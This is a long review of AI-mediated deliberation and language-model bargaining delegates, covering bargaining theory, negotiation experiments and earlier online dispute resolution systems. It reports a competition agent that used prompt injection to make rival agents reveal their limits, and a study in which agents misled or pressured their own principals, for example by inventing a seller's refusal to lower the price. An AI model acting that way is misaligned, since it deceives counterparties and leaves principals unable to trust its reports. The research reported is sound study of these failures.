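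A regulator could apply this to AI development by issuing a limited number of permits for large training runs and giving each firm half, instead of letting the leader train as much as it likes. Either firm might then buy or sell permits. An AI mediator could run the bidding, but only a law or an earlier agreement could create the permits. Intermediate rights aren't always better, though. Segal and Whinston examined a rule that lets one side take the object if it pays fixed damages. If values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best level of damages is 1/2, which is the other side's average loss. Damages close to 0 or 1 work worse than giving one side the full right to the object.

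The parties could also sign up before the buyer learns their value and the seller their cost. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet designed a mechanism that produces honest reports, efficient trade and balanced payments, but some people expect to lose from it once they learn their value or cost. If the two sides in the example agree beforehand to share the expected gains equally, each expects to gain 1/12. But a buyer whose value turns out to be below about 0.41 then expects a loss, as does a seller whose cost turns out to be above about 0.59. In roughly two negotiations out of three, at least one side would like to withdraw. AI could make standing agreements of this kind cheap to draft and run, but they would still need some other means of enforcement.

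AI could contribute most by checking what the parties report. A mediator that knew both firms' exact numbers could name a price between them, but ranges may be enough. Suppose the mediator reads both firms' accounts, supply contracts and computing schedules, and establishes that the pause would cost the leader between 30 and 50 and be worth between 60 and 90 to its rival. The ranges no longer overlap, so the theorem doesn't apply, and any price from 50 to 60 suits both firms whatever their exact numbers are. Most firms would refuse to show a rival's lawyer those documents, but they might show them to software that could prove it had deleted them.

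The theorem also assumes that the two numbers are independent, which is doubtful for two firms in the same race. The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* cites 1992 work by Philip Reny and Preston McAfee on how the distribution of information affects the result. When the numbers are related, a mediator can learn something about each firm's honesty from the other's report.

Verification works better for costs than for how much each party values an outcome, because costs such as payroll and electricity leave records. A developer's expected gain from winning the race is a guess in its executives' heads, and no file records what clean air is worth to the family with the asthmatic child. The firms also choose which files to hand over. If AI delegates were guaranteed to be honest, the theorem's assumption of strategic behaviour would fail, but each principal would do better with a delegate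 that exaggerated a little while the other side's was honest.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiment on AI mediation dealt with political opinions, where nobody had a price to hide. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator at Google DeepMind and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He proposed that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the procedure took about 15 minutes:

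1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election with equal votes selects the best ones.
4. The members rank the selected statements. The winner goes back to the group, and each member privately writes a critique of it.
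5. The system drafts revised statements from the critiques. The members rank these, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. In the comparison with human mediators, 439 people took part in 75 groups, and one randomly chosen person in each group acted as mediator. These mediators were trained to write statements and were promised a generous bonus for each one the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

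The machine's 56% is a modest lead over amateurs, and the comparison left out the critique stage. The machine also wrote longer statements, though participants still endorsed them more strongly after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but found no significant difference in how fairly the two sets of statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view. The machine's speed may matter more than its 56%, because it took seconds and people took several minutes.

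Tessler and colleagues measured division by subtracting the minority's share of the group from the majority's, so a higher score means less division. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and a group split four to one scores 60. Across three sets of participants, the score rose by about 8 points after mediation. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises the score by 40 points, so the average effect is equivalent to roughly one such change in every five discussions. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

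A further 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without mediation, and their division didn't change, so exposure to other views alone does not explain why the mediated groups converged. The AI may not have been essential, though. In an exploratory analysis, groups also converged in the rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, and Tessler and colleagues suggest that the private back-and-forth itself may have caused the convergence.

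They then repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, in three weekly sessions in 2023. Division fell by a similar amount overall. Opinions moved in a common direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit didn't move. The same team ran this replication with the same system, so it shows that the result extends to a more representative group, but not that other researchers can reproduce it.

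### Criticisms and later proposals

Some critics think the machine optimises for the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several of their arguments. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with the free exchange that deliberation is supposed to be, and that Habermas himself didn't make consensus the goal of deliberation. Palomo Hernández points out that choosing training data and a voting rule already involves taking a view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also warn that technical fixes of this kind can take the politics out of political questions.

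Tessler and colleagues answer part of this by using a weaker sense of agreement. A member may endorse a statement as a fair account of the group's views, including its disagreements. A follow-up by Tessler and others, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), defines common ground as what participants accept for the purposes of the conversation without necessarily believing it. On this view, mediation clarifies what people disagree about, and a vote or a structured negotiation follows.

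In an example assessment, *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine doesn't inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. It also can't check facts, so ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. In a negotiation, it would accept a firm's false account of its costs as true.

### Agreeing with a statement and agreeing to pay

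Tessler and colleagues list contract negotiation among the possible uses of their approach, but their experiments tested nothing like it. Endorsing a statement about the minimum wage had no material consequences for participants, so they had little reason to misrepresent their views. The experiments therefore lacked the private stakes that, in the theorem, make bargaining hard.

The same procedure would invite manipulation if participants had a material stake in the result. People in the minority made up 29% of the groups on average and had a weight of 29% in the first statements, which rose to 36% after the critiques. Tessler and colleagues reasonably count this as protection for dissenters. But if the statement decided who had to cut emissions or pause a training run, each participant would have a reason to overstate her objections. Tessler and colleagues make good faith a condition for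 fair use.

An experiment closer to the coordination problem would give each participant a secret reservation value, pay everyone according to the deal they reached, and compare an AI mediator with sealed offers and with unaided talk. If the values were uniformly distributed, strategic players could capture at most 84% of the possible gain. If players using the mediator captured more, they would have been more honest than the theory assumes, and the experimenters would then have to check whether they stayed honest after learning that they could earn more by exaggerating.

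Mediation is still useful before the bargaining starts. Two developers that want to pause have to agree on what counts as training a larger model. An AI mediator could save them weeks by drafting a definition and revising it in response to each side's private objections. Each developer would still want the definition that restrained it least, but they would know which clause they disagreed on.

*Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the remaining bottleneck in AI mediation. A mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. A representative could endorse a statement that its principal has never read, and that endorsement would be even weaker evidence than the principal's own that the principal would pay to carry the statement out.

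## Language-model agents as bargaining delegates

An AI delegate can endorse a statement for its principal, and it can also agree to a price that the principal then has to pay. Some large companies, including Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone, already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers (MIT Sloan, 2026). Making agreements easier to reach will help people only if these agents find deals worth making and protect the interests of those they represent. Ideally, the split of the surplus would also depend on the parties' positions rather than on which models they chose. Researchers have begun to test whether agents meet these standards, mostly with small or imaginary sums.

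### A week of trading at Anthropic

The test closest to ordinary life is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long second-hand market among the AI developer's staff in December 2025. Anthropic's model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each employee then received an agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anyone, and the employees later brought in the goods and exchanged them.

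Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once, only one of which counted. In the real one and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the remaining two, each person's agent had an even chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees didn't know which market was real or how the four differed.

The real market produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and 46% of the employees Anthropic asked said they would pay for such a service. Most of the deals presumably left both sides better off, but one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

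Anthropic then compared prices for the same items across the four markets. On average, Opus agents sold an item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents and bought one for $2.45 less. The average price was $20.05, so these gaps are about 13% and 12% of it. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and for $65 when Opus did. These comparisons cover only completed deals, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may overstate the gap if Opus was better at finding promising opportunities.

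The people with weaker agents apparently didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), where 4 meant fair to both, employees gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. But an average near 4 could also come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. Anthropic also asked people to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily arise if nobody noticed a difference, but with only 28 people it could also arise if quite a few did. Outside an experiment, the difference would be even harder to notice, because people would never see what another agent could have got them.

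The participants were volunteers at an AI company trading with colleagues, and had little reason to cheat each other. Anthropic also sells both models, so it benefits if customers believe a better model gets them better deals. Anthropic's result is easier to trust because Zhu, Sun and colleagues had already found that weaker agents lose money to stronger ones in simulated consumer purchases.

### How much of the surplus agents find

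The best possible deals in Anthropic's market can't be calculated because nobody knows what the snowboard was worth to each employee. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) avoided this problem by inventing a wholesale contract whose best outcome they could calculate.

A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that both are equally likely. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

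If demand is strong, the best order is 80 units. The buyer can expect to sell about 76 of them for about 4,560. Making the 80 units costs 2,400, which leaves a surplus of about 2,160 to divide. If demand is weak, the best order is 40 units and the surplus is about 960.

Liang and Xu tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in 9,840 negotiations. In the 2,160 core negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. The strongest model from each company averaged 98.9% of the surplus and the weakest 91.0%.

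However, the agents were slow, taking 2.98 rounds on average when perfectly strategic players would have needed 1.25. Liang and Xu multiplied each side's payoff by a fixed factor below 1 for every round of delay. If the factor is 0.9 for both sides, a deal in round three is worth 81% of the same deal in round one. Across the four combinations of factors they tried, delay wasted between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus.

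Those losses depend on the factors Liang and Xu chose, some as low as 0.4, for what they describe as a stress test. Two agents can exchange three rounds of offers in a few minutes, so a real company would lose almost nothing from the delay unless a manager had to approve every offer.

Some agents also signed contracts that lost money, against their instructions. This happened in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, 0.6% between the middle ones and none between the strongest. Most cases came from two older models without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o-mini (with a loss-making rate of 36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). Usually the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. For example, a buyer that forgot about unsold stock would value 80 units at 4,800, and would lose about 140 if it paid 4,700. A short program could catch such errors before an agent signed.

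The 95.4% of the surplus captured in Liang and Xu's game is consistent with the 84% maximum under Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem in the earlier example. The theorem applies when neither side can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. In their game, a deal is worth making whether demand is strong or weak, and the seller knows this.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TERMS-Bench, a test in which 13 models each haggled over a price in 1,800 episodes with a computer program that had a hidden reservation value. In a third of the episodes, no price suited both sides, so the negotiation should have failed. The models almost always recognised this. Only one ever agreed to a deal in such an episode, and it did so in about one in 600.

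When a deal was possible, 12 of the 13 models reached agreement in more than 90% of negotiations, but the models' shares of the surplus varied widely. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro agreed 99.9% of the time and kept 52% of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 agreed almost as often and kept 69%. GPT-4o-mini kept 19%, less than a crude rule that moved just 1% closer to its own limit with each offer.

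A company that judged its agent by the number of deals it closed would miss these differences. But the program on the other side followed a fixed formula and never tried to deceive anyone for gain. The experiment shows that models can walk away from a bad deal, but it does not show whether two strategic agents could overcome the obstacle that hidden information creates.

### Who gets the larger share

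When Liang and Xu's models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share of the surplus depended heavily on the provider. It was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Liang and Xu then had the strongest model from each company negotiate with the other two. Their results give the following buyer's shares:

| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
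|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| **Gemini-3-Pro sells** | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| **Qwen3-Max sells** | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max got the best terms of any buyer from each of the three sellers, but as a seller it conceded the most to each of the three buyers. It would have served a company well in purchasing but poorly in sales, even though it is a capable model that captures nearly all of the available surplus.

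Liang and Xu describe Gemini as the strongest model in these mixed pairings, partly because it took 67% on average as a buyer. But that average includes the 79% it took from Qwen, by far the softest seller, while Qwen's average of about 60% against other companies' models comes only from the two tougher sellers. Qwen comes out ahead when buyers are compared against the same seller.

It is unclear from the experiment why the companies' models differ. The three providers ranked in the same order when Liang and Xu removed all messages and let the agents exchange only numbers, so persuasive language can't be the whole reason. Differences in training are a plausible cause, and a company could change its training in the next release without telling anyone. Whoever chooses the model for both sides could therefore bias the result.

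When two OpenAI models bargained with each other, the stronger one did better, as it did at Anthropic. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when selling to GPT-5.2.

Patience mattered most. The buyer took about 40% of the surplus when delay hurt it much more than the seller, and about 71% when the positions were reversed. In theory those shares should have been about 13% and 91%. The models settled closer to an even split, which helps the weaker party at the stronger one's expense. A principal who would lose little by waiting might reasonably object that her agent had given away her advantage.

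Patience, model strength, the level of demand and who moved first together explained only about 15% of the variation in how agents divided the surplus. That figure leaves out the provider, which would explain some more. A company could probably predict its average share over thousands of contracts, but it would be much less able to predict its share of a single one.

### Instructions and attacks

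Two people using the same model can have very different agents because they write different prompts, or instructions for the model. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and negotiated with every other over a chair's price, a tenancy and a job offer. The 2025 version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations and 253 participants, and describes in detail which prompts worked. The version published in 2026 covers 182,812 negotiations and 286 participants.

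Vaccaro and colleagues used another model to score each prompt for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals than cold agents but got a smaller share of the deals they reached. They still earned more overall in the tenancy and job negotiations, where the parties could trade one term for another. Dominant agents got more from the deals they made but created less value for the two sides together. A person who needs an agreement might therefore prefer a warm agent, while someone with good alternatives might prefer a dominant one.

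The agent that claimed the most value used a prompt injection, which is text in a message that the other model mistakes for an instruction. It got opposing agents to reveal what they were prepared to offer, then pushed for terms at least that good. In the factory example, this would be like getting the factory's agent to reveal that it would accept 60. The other agents rated the experience among the worst in the competition, which kept the attacking agent from winning overall. The attacking agent's author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation tools.

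Before each negotiation, the best all-round agent worked out its priorities, its limits and what the other side probably wanted. It had safeguards to keep its planning notes secret. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked near the top for value created, value claimed and the other side's satisfaction.

GPT-4o-mini also signed loss-making contracts more often than any other model Liang and Xu tested, and it kept the least in TERMS-Bench. A stronger model might plan ahead without being told to and might resist a simple injection. The success of particular prompts in this competition may therefore be weak evidence about current models, although agents still need to protect their principals' secrets.

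Liang and Xu also describe an experiment in which Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) kept the model the same and varied the people who wrote the prompts. Differences between the prompt writers carried over into their agents' results and grew larger. Anthropic's findings seem to conflict with this. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices, and aggressive buyers paid no less. The results are compatible if agents do better with a careful plan but not with a mere request to be tough.

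This matters for Krier's proposal to give everyone a basic agent, because people who knew how to instruct it could still do better even if everyone had the same model. It is unclear whether extra computing power would also help. Liang and Xu found that more reasoning made GPT-5.2 faster but didn't change how the surplus was divided. But both sides had the same amount of reasoning in each run, so neither could gain an advantage from it. To test whether rich users would benefit, researchers would have to give one side more computing power than the other.

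Larger markets create another opportunity for manipulation, because an agent can't study every offer with equal care. If agents tended to take the first acceptable offer, sellers would compete to reply quickly instead of offering better terms. Anthropic expects sellers may learn to design their offers to catch agents' attention, much as they now do with people. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, an open-source simulated market released in 2025, lets researchers study how agents behave in such markets.

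### Knowing what the other side wants

A good negotiator concedes points that matter little to her and asks for something more valuable in return. To do this, she has to know what the other side wants. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tests whether agents can use that knowledge.

Cosentino and colleagues had two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The agents had to settle ten terms, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty, and each had private priorities. In some negotiations, the buyer, the seller or both received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The researchers scored every deal on a scale from 0, for terms barely better than walking away, to 1, for an agent's ideal contract.

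| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's average score | Seller's average score | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller's score fell slightly. That fall could be due to chance, since each row covers only 100 negotiations, but the list clearly gave the seller no large advantage.

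The agents' written reasoning usually identified the other side's priorities correctly and early on, but sellers then tended to offer what the buyer wanted without asking for anything in return. For instance, when a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the final price was about the same as when the buyer gave way. The first price either agent mentioned predicted the final price much better than how much the two sides cared about price.

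Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix this by requiring each agent to name something to give and something to demand before every offer. When agents knew each other's priorities, the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. The individual proposals made sense, but the agents didn't connect them into a plan that lasted several rounds.

Zhang and colleagues found a related weakness in newer models. In some episodes, but not others, the program's messages gave honest clues about how firmly it would bargain. All 13 models kept about 1 to 6 percentage points less of the surplus when the messages included these clues. Friendly wording seemed to make them concede too much. The effect shrank when the researchers used real product prices from Amazon, probably because an agent relies less on the other side's tone when it has a market price to refer to.

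Zhang and colleagues also gave models the exact probabilities for the program's hidden limit, urgency and stance. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the best possible play, but 18% for Claude Opus 4.6. So better information helps some agents a little, but they leave much of it unused.

For now, agents' inability to exploit what they learn about the other side makes honesty safer. In the car experiment, the two sides' combined score rose from 1.10 when neither knew the other's priorities to 1.15 when both did. People who understood that rival agents had this weakness could safely reveal more. But they would have to stop as soon as someone built an agent that could exploit the information, and they might not find out in time.

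### What agents tell the people they represent

Anthropic's agents never consulted anyone once the market opened, and Anthropic doesn't recommend that arrangement for real use. The obvious safeguard is to let the principal answer questions and approve the final deal. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined how such involvement changes an agent's behaviour.

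One study ran seven negotiation games 11,200 times with eight models. In the standard version, both agents received their principals' preferences in writing and then acted alone. In the other version, one agent had to learn the preferences by talking to its principal, could ask further questions during the negotiation, and needed approval to close the deal. Another language model played the principal.

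Agents with a principal present earned 13.7% more on average. They conceded in smaller steps and opened more aggressively in most games. But much of this gain probably came at the other side's expense. The gain was 26% in a game where two players divide a fixed $100, and there was no significant improvement in the two games where both players could gain by trading different goods.

Having a principal also made agents more dishonest and error-prone. Agents misled or wrongly pressured their own principals in 14.3% of games. In one case, an agent urged its principal to accept a deal, claiming that the seller wouldn't lower the price, although the seller had never said so. Another told the other side that a target was "non-negotiable" after its principal had described it as flexible. The share of agents that misinformed or pressured the other side, or brought in terms outside the negotiation,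 rose from 2.6% without a principal to 5.5% with one.

Longer conversations, which gave agents more opportunities to go wrong, explained only about a third of that increase. When the principal replied to everything with a neutral message such as "I'll leave it to you", agents still misled or wrongly pressured their principals in 8.6% of games, and they no longer earned more than agents acting alone. Pan and colleagues found no sign that misconduct improved an agent's results, which makes it look more like a malfunction than a bargaining tactic.

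Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or wrongly pressured its principal in half of its games, Claude Sonnet 5 in 16% and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the transcripts, which is a reason to have people check a sample of them. Real principals might also be more suspicious or less attentive than simulated ones.

The principals in this experiment couldn't see the two agents' messages to each other, so they had to approve deals based on their own agent's account. A person who approves a false summary hasn't really approved the deal. Software could reduce this risk by showing the principal the other side's actual offer next to the agent's description of it. Reading the offer would take the principal more time, but much less than conducting the whole negotiation.

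### High-stakes bargaining

These experiments involved small sums or none, and nearly all the negotiations had only two sides. An exception is *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which used games with several players to compare people, language models and agents built to calculate probabilities. The calculating agents earned the most by making aggressive proposals, which the other players often rejected. A rejection does little harm in a game with many rounds, but it could be disastrous in a negotiation that the parties might abandon. Experiments that give one of three parties a veto raise further problems.

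Suppose two AI developers used delegates to negotiate a joint pause in training. They would presumably choose the strongest models available. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the strongest models rarely signed loss-making contracts, but they had a formula for their profits. A developer can only guess how much it would lose from a pause, so a simple program couldn't check whether a deal was in the developer's interest. If the executives gave their agent a bad estimate, it might bargain skilfully and still accept a terrible agreement.

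The developers would also be much more attractive targets. Participants in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition devised prompt injections for prizes such as recognition and free training. A rival could spend millions to discover the longest pause that a developer would accept. The developer could keep this limit from its agent, but the agent would then have to keep consulting the developer, and Pan and colleagues saw agents mislead their principals during such consultations. A separate program could hold the limit and answer only yes or no to each proposed deal. Like a mediator that handles private offers, it would have to restrict the number of questions.

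Newer models may remove some of these weaknesses, but a newer version doesn't always bargain better. In TERMS-Bench, GPT-5.5 kept 61% of the surplus compared with 53% for GPT-5.4, while Claude Opus 4.7 kept 66% compared with 69% for its predecessor. Developers would need to test the exact models and instructions they planned to use, preferably against the other side's model. Qwen3-Max's share as a seller ranged from 9% to 34% depending on the buyer.

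None of the experiments gave an agent a reason to sign an agreement and then break it. Anthropic's employees gave their goods to people they would see at work the next day, and in the simulations the software recorded each side's payoff. The evidence is therefore only about reaching a deal. Agents could already help two developers work through combinations of pause lengths, computing limits and payments far faster than their lawyers could, provided people on both sides read the terms before accepting them.

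## Earlier online dispute resolution and automated negotiation

Long before language models could bargain, companies and governments built software to settle disputes and negotiate contracts. These systems handled real money between people who often had good reason not to pay or even reply. The experiments with AI delegates did not include these problems.

### When the operator holds the money

eBay began with human effort. In an interview in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Evolution of ODR*, Ethan Katsh, who ran the first trial, recalls that eBay linked to his service around March 1999 and about 200 disputes arrived within two weeks. Nobody had handled so many online before. He thinks those 200 probably took more human work than the 60 million a year that eBay handled later.

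Colin Rule ran online dispute resolution for eBay and its payment company PayPal from 2003 to 2011, and software took over most of the work. Suppose a buyer pays $80 for a camera lens that never arrives. The process went roughly as follows:

1. The buyer picks the problem from a short list and says whether she wants a refund or the lens.
2. The seller receives a structured message and can refund her, offer something else or supply proof of delivery.
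3. If they don't agree by a deadline, the buyer can ask eBay or PayPal to decide.

PayPal could freeze the $80 when the buyer complained and return it to her if the seller lost. eBay could suspend the seller's account. A seller who ignored the complaint still risked losing the money and perhaps his business.

Most of the disputes were over small amounts, typically $70 to $100, and software handled 90% of them without human involvement, according to PYMNTS's *A People's Court For Cyber Disputes*. The other 10% would still be six million disputes a year. The 90% figure doesn't measure fairness or satisfaction, since it includes buyers who gave up as well as those who got their money back.

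The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Moves From E-Commerce to the Courts* compares eBay's 60 million disputes with the caseload of the whole US civil court system, which is smaller. The comparison makes eBay's process look more impressive than it is, because hardly anyone would sue over an $80 lens. But without that process, most of those buyers would have had no remedy.

eBay paid for all this because unresolved disputes put people off buying. Rule, in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, puts the site's sales at more than $80 billion a year, so even a 0.1% increase would be worth $80 million in trade. The same motive could tempt an operator to favour its largest sellers.

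Rule later co-founded Modria, which offered online dispute resolution to others. Tyler Technologies bought the company in 2017, according to his professional biography, *Colin Rule*. Online dispute resolution proved harder in courts. Pew points out that eBay's users had already managed to buy something online, whereas some people in a legal dispute aren't comfortable with the technology.

### Hidden offers

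The American company Cybersettle dealt mainly with insurance claims, in which the two sides often disagree only about the amount. The insurer enters an offer and the claimant's lawyer enters a demand, neither can see the other's figure, and the claim settles if the figures overlap (Insurance Journal, 2004).

Suppose a pedestrian breaks her wrist on a damaged pavement. The city would pay up to $14,000, and she would accept $11,000. Each side enters three figures in advance, and the software settles the claim at the midpoint of the first pair that overlaps.

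| Round | City's offer | Claimant's demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8,000 | $20,000 | No deal |
| 2 | $10,000 | $15,000 | No deal |
| 3 | $13,000 | $12,000 | They settle at $12,500 |

If she had demanded $13,500 in the last round, they would have missed a deal with a surplus of $3,000. Each side still has a reason to shift its figure in its own favor, as in the earlier sealed-price game.

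But hiding the figures makes a failed attempt less risky. An official told Government Technology that New York City had been reluctant to reveal the most it would pay, because that figure would become the starting point if the claim went to litigation. With Cybersettle, a claimant whose bid failed didn't learn the city's number. Encryption hid the figures even from Cybersettle's staff.

New York was the first city to try Cybersettle's system, in a two-year pilot that it hoped would help settle more of the 24,000 claims it faced each year. One lawyer settled a claim from home at around midnight, according to PropertyCasualty360's *New York City Settling Claims Via The Web* (2004). By 2004, the system had produced 83,000 transactions and more than half a billion dollars in settlements, according to Claims Journal (2004). That is about $6,000 per transaction. The totals are the company's own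 and exclude failed attempts, so they don't show a settlement rate.

Using Cybersettle was voluntary, but a claimant who didn't settle could sue, and the city couldn't ignore a lawsuit. Blind bidding seems to have remained a specialised tool, useful when both sides expect to settle and only the price is in doubt.

### Software that trades on stated preferences

Many disputes involve more than a price. In Smartsettle, a Canadian system that grew out of the engineer Ernest Thiessen's research on water conflicts, each side rates the possible outcomes on every issue and keeps those ratings private. The software suggests packages, and once the parties accept one, it searches for another that both would rate more highly.

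Suppose a client has agreed to pay a builder £10,000 to repair a roof in eight weeks. Each week sooner is worth £400 to her and costs him £100. If he finishes four weeks sooner and she pays £1,000 more, she gains £600 (£1,600 minus £1,000) and so does he (£1,000 minus £400). They might never find that trade if they haggled over the payment alone.

The client can still exploit the software. If she claims that each week is worth only £300 and the software divides the reported gain equally, she pays £800 more instead of £1,000. She then gains £800 and the builder gains £400. But if she claims only £100 a week, the software finds no gain to divide and the repair takes eight weeks.

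Smartsettle can't make anyone take part, and there is no evidence that it handles nearly as many cases as eBay. Its best-known success came in 2019, when newspapers reported that a simpler version, based on blind bidding, had settled an English claim for £2,000 in under an hour.

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which began in 2010, has software on both sides of each negotiation. Researchers submit agents, and the organisers give each agent a formula that scores every possible deal and is hidden from its opponent. In the early contests, a pair of agents had three minutes to exchange offers.

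The better agents usually reached agreement, often on terms close to the best available for both sides. HardHeaded, the winner in 2011, conceded very little until the deadline was close. This strategy works well against agents that concede readily, but two agents using it can run out of time, so the best strategy depended on which other agents had entered.

Software could trade one issue for another well before language models, provided somebody first wrote down what each side wanted. That condition was hard to meet because few people could score every combination of price, date and warranty. Later contests gave agents only a partial ranking of the possible deals. Language models can ask people about their preferences in ordinary conversation, as Anthropic's did before its office market. This may be a bigger advance than anything they add to the bargaining itself.

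### Walmart's small suppliers

Pactum, a company with Estonian founders, sells a chatbot that negotiates with suppliers on behalf of large buyers. Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, describes how it works. The buyer first decides what it wants on price, delivery, payment dates and quality, which of these it would trade for another, and what it will never accept. The chatbot then questions a person at the supplier to learn the supplier's preferences, and looks for the terms that are best for the buyer and still satisfactory to the supplier.

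Walmart tried this in Canada with suppliers of goods it uses itself, such as carts and store equipment. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of participating suppliers, against a goal of 20%, in an average of 11 days, according to ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*. Walmart saved 1.5%. After it extended the scheme to the United States, Chile and South Africa, the agreement rate rose to 68% and the savings to 3%. Both agreement rates exclude suppliers that declined to take part.

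MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* gives a higher, later figure for Walmart's average savings from the chatbot, 7% to 10%, after the company had extended its use to medium-sized suppliers. These figures ultimately come from the companies. Pactum's 2021 price list included an option for it to take 25% of a customer's first-year gains, so it had a reason to count the gains generously. None of these accounts reports a careful test, which would pick suppliers at random for the chatbot and compare them with suppliers left on the old terms.

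Still, the scheme is good evidence that transaction costs can prevent worthwhile negotiations. Walmart had previously given small suppliers standard terms because a buyer's time cost more than a better deal would save. The chatbot can run 2,000 negotiations at once. Another of Pactum's pricing options combined an annual licence with a fee for each successful negotiation, starting at $600. Savings of 3% on a contract worth $20,000 a year would cover a $600 fee in the first year.

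It is less clear how much of the savings was new value. A supplier that borrows at 12% a year would give a discount of up to 1% to be paid a month sooner. If Walmart can borrow at 5%, paying a month sooner costs it about 0.4%, so any discount between 0.4% and 1% benefits both. But in the Canadian pilot, Walmart got lower prices and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. That looks more like Walmart taking a larger share of the existing value, unless suppliers gained enough in other ways. Some did get better termination terms or the chance to sell more.

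Suppliers seem to have liked the process. About 75% preferred the chatbot to a person, according to a Bloomberg report cited in FOX Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, and 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer, according to surveys cited by MIT Sloan Management Review. Neither result shows that they got good terms, since even people with weaker agents in Anthropic's market rated their deals as fair.

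The early Walmart results also provide little evidence about language models. MIT Sloan Management Review describes these tools as deterministic, with no possibility of surprise results. By July 2026, Liang and Xu were describing Pactum's agents at Walmart as language models that dealt with thousands of suppliers. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics, reports that Walmart now lets AI agree on some terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, while at Maersk a person approves the final agreement.

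### When the other side doesn't answer

British Columbia and the European Union both built public websites for disputes, and the two treated silence in opposite ways.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which opened in 2016, hears small claims of up to $5,000, condominium disputes, and several other kinds of case. An online questionnaire first gives people free legal information. People used it 35,146 times in the year to March 2025, and only a quarter of those uses led to a claim (Civil Resolution Tribunal, *2024/2025 Annual Report*, 2025). After somebody files a claim, the parties can negotiate online, then with a case manager's help. If they don't settle, a tribunal member decides the case, and courts will enforce the decision like one of their own.

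A respondent who ignores the claim can lose by default, and 1,009 did that year. But the tribunal also cancelled 73 default or non-compliance decisions in the same year, generally because the respondent had never received the notice.

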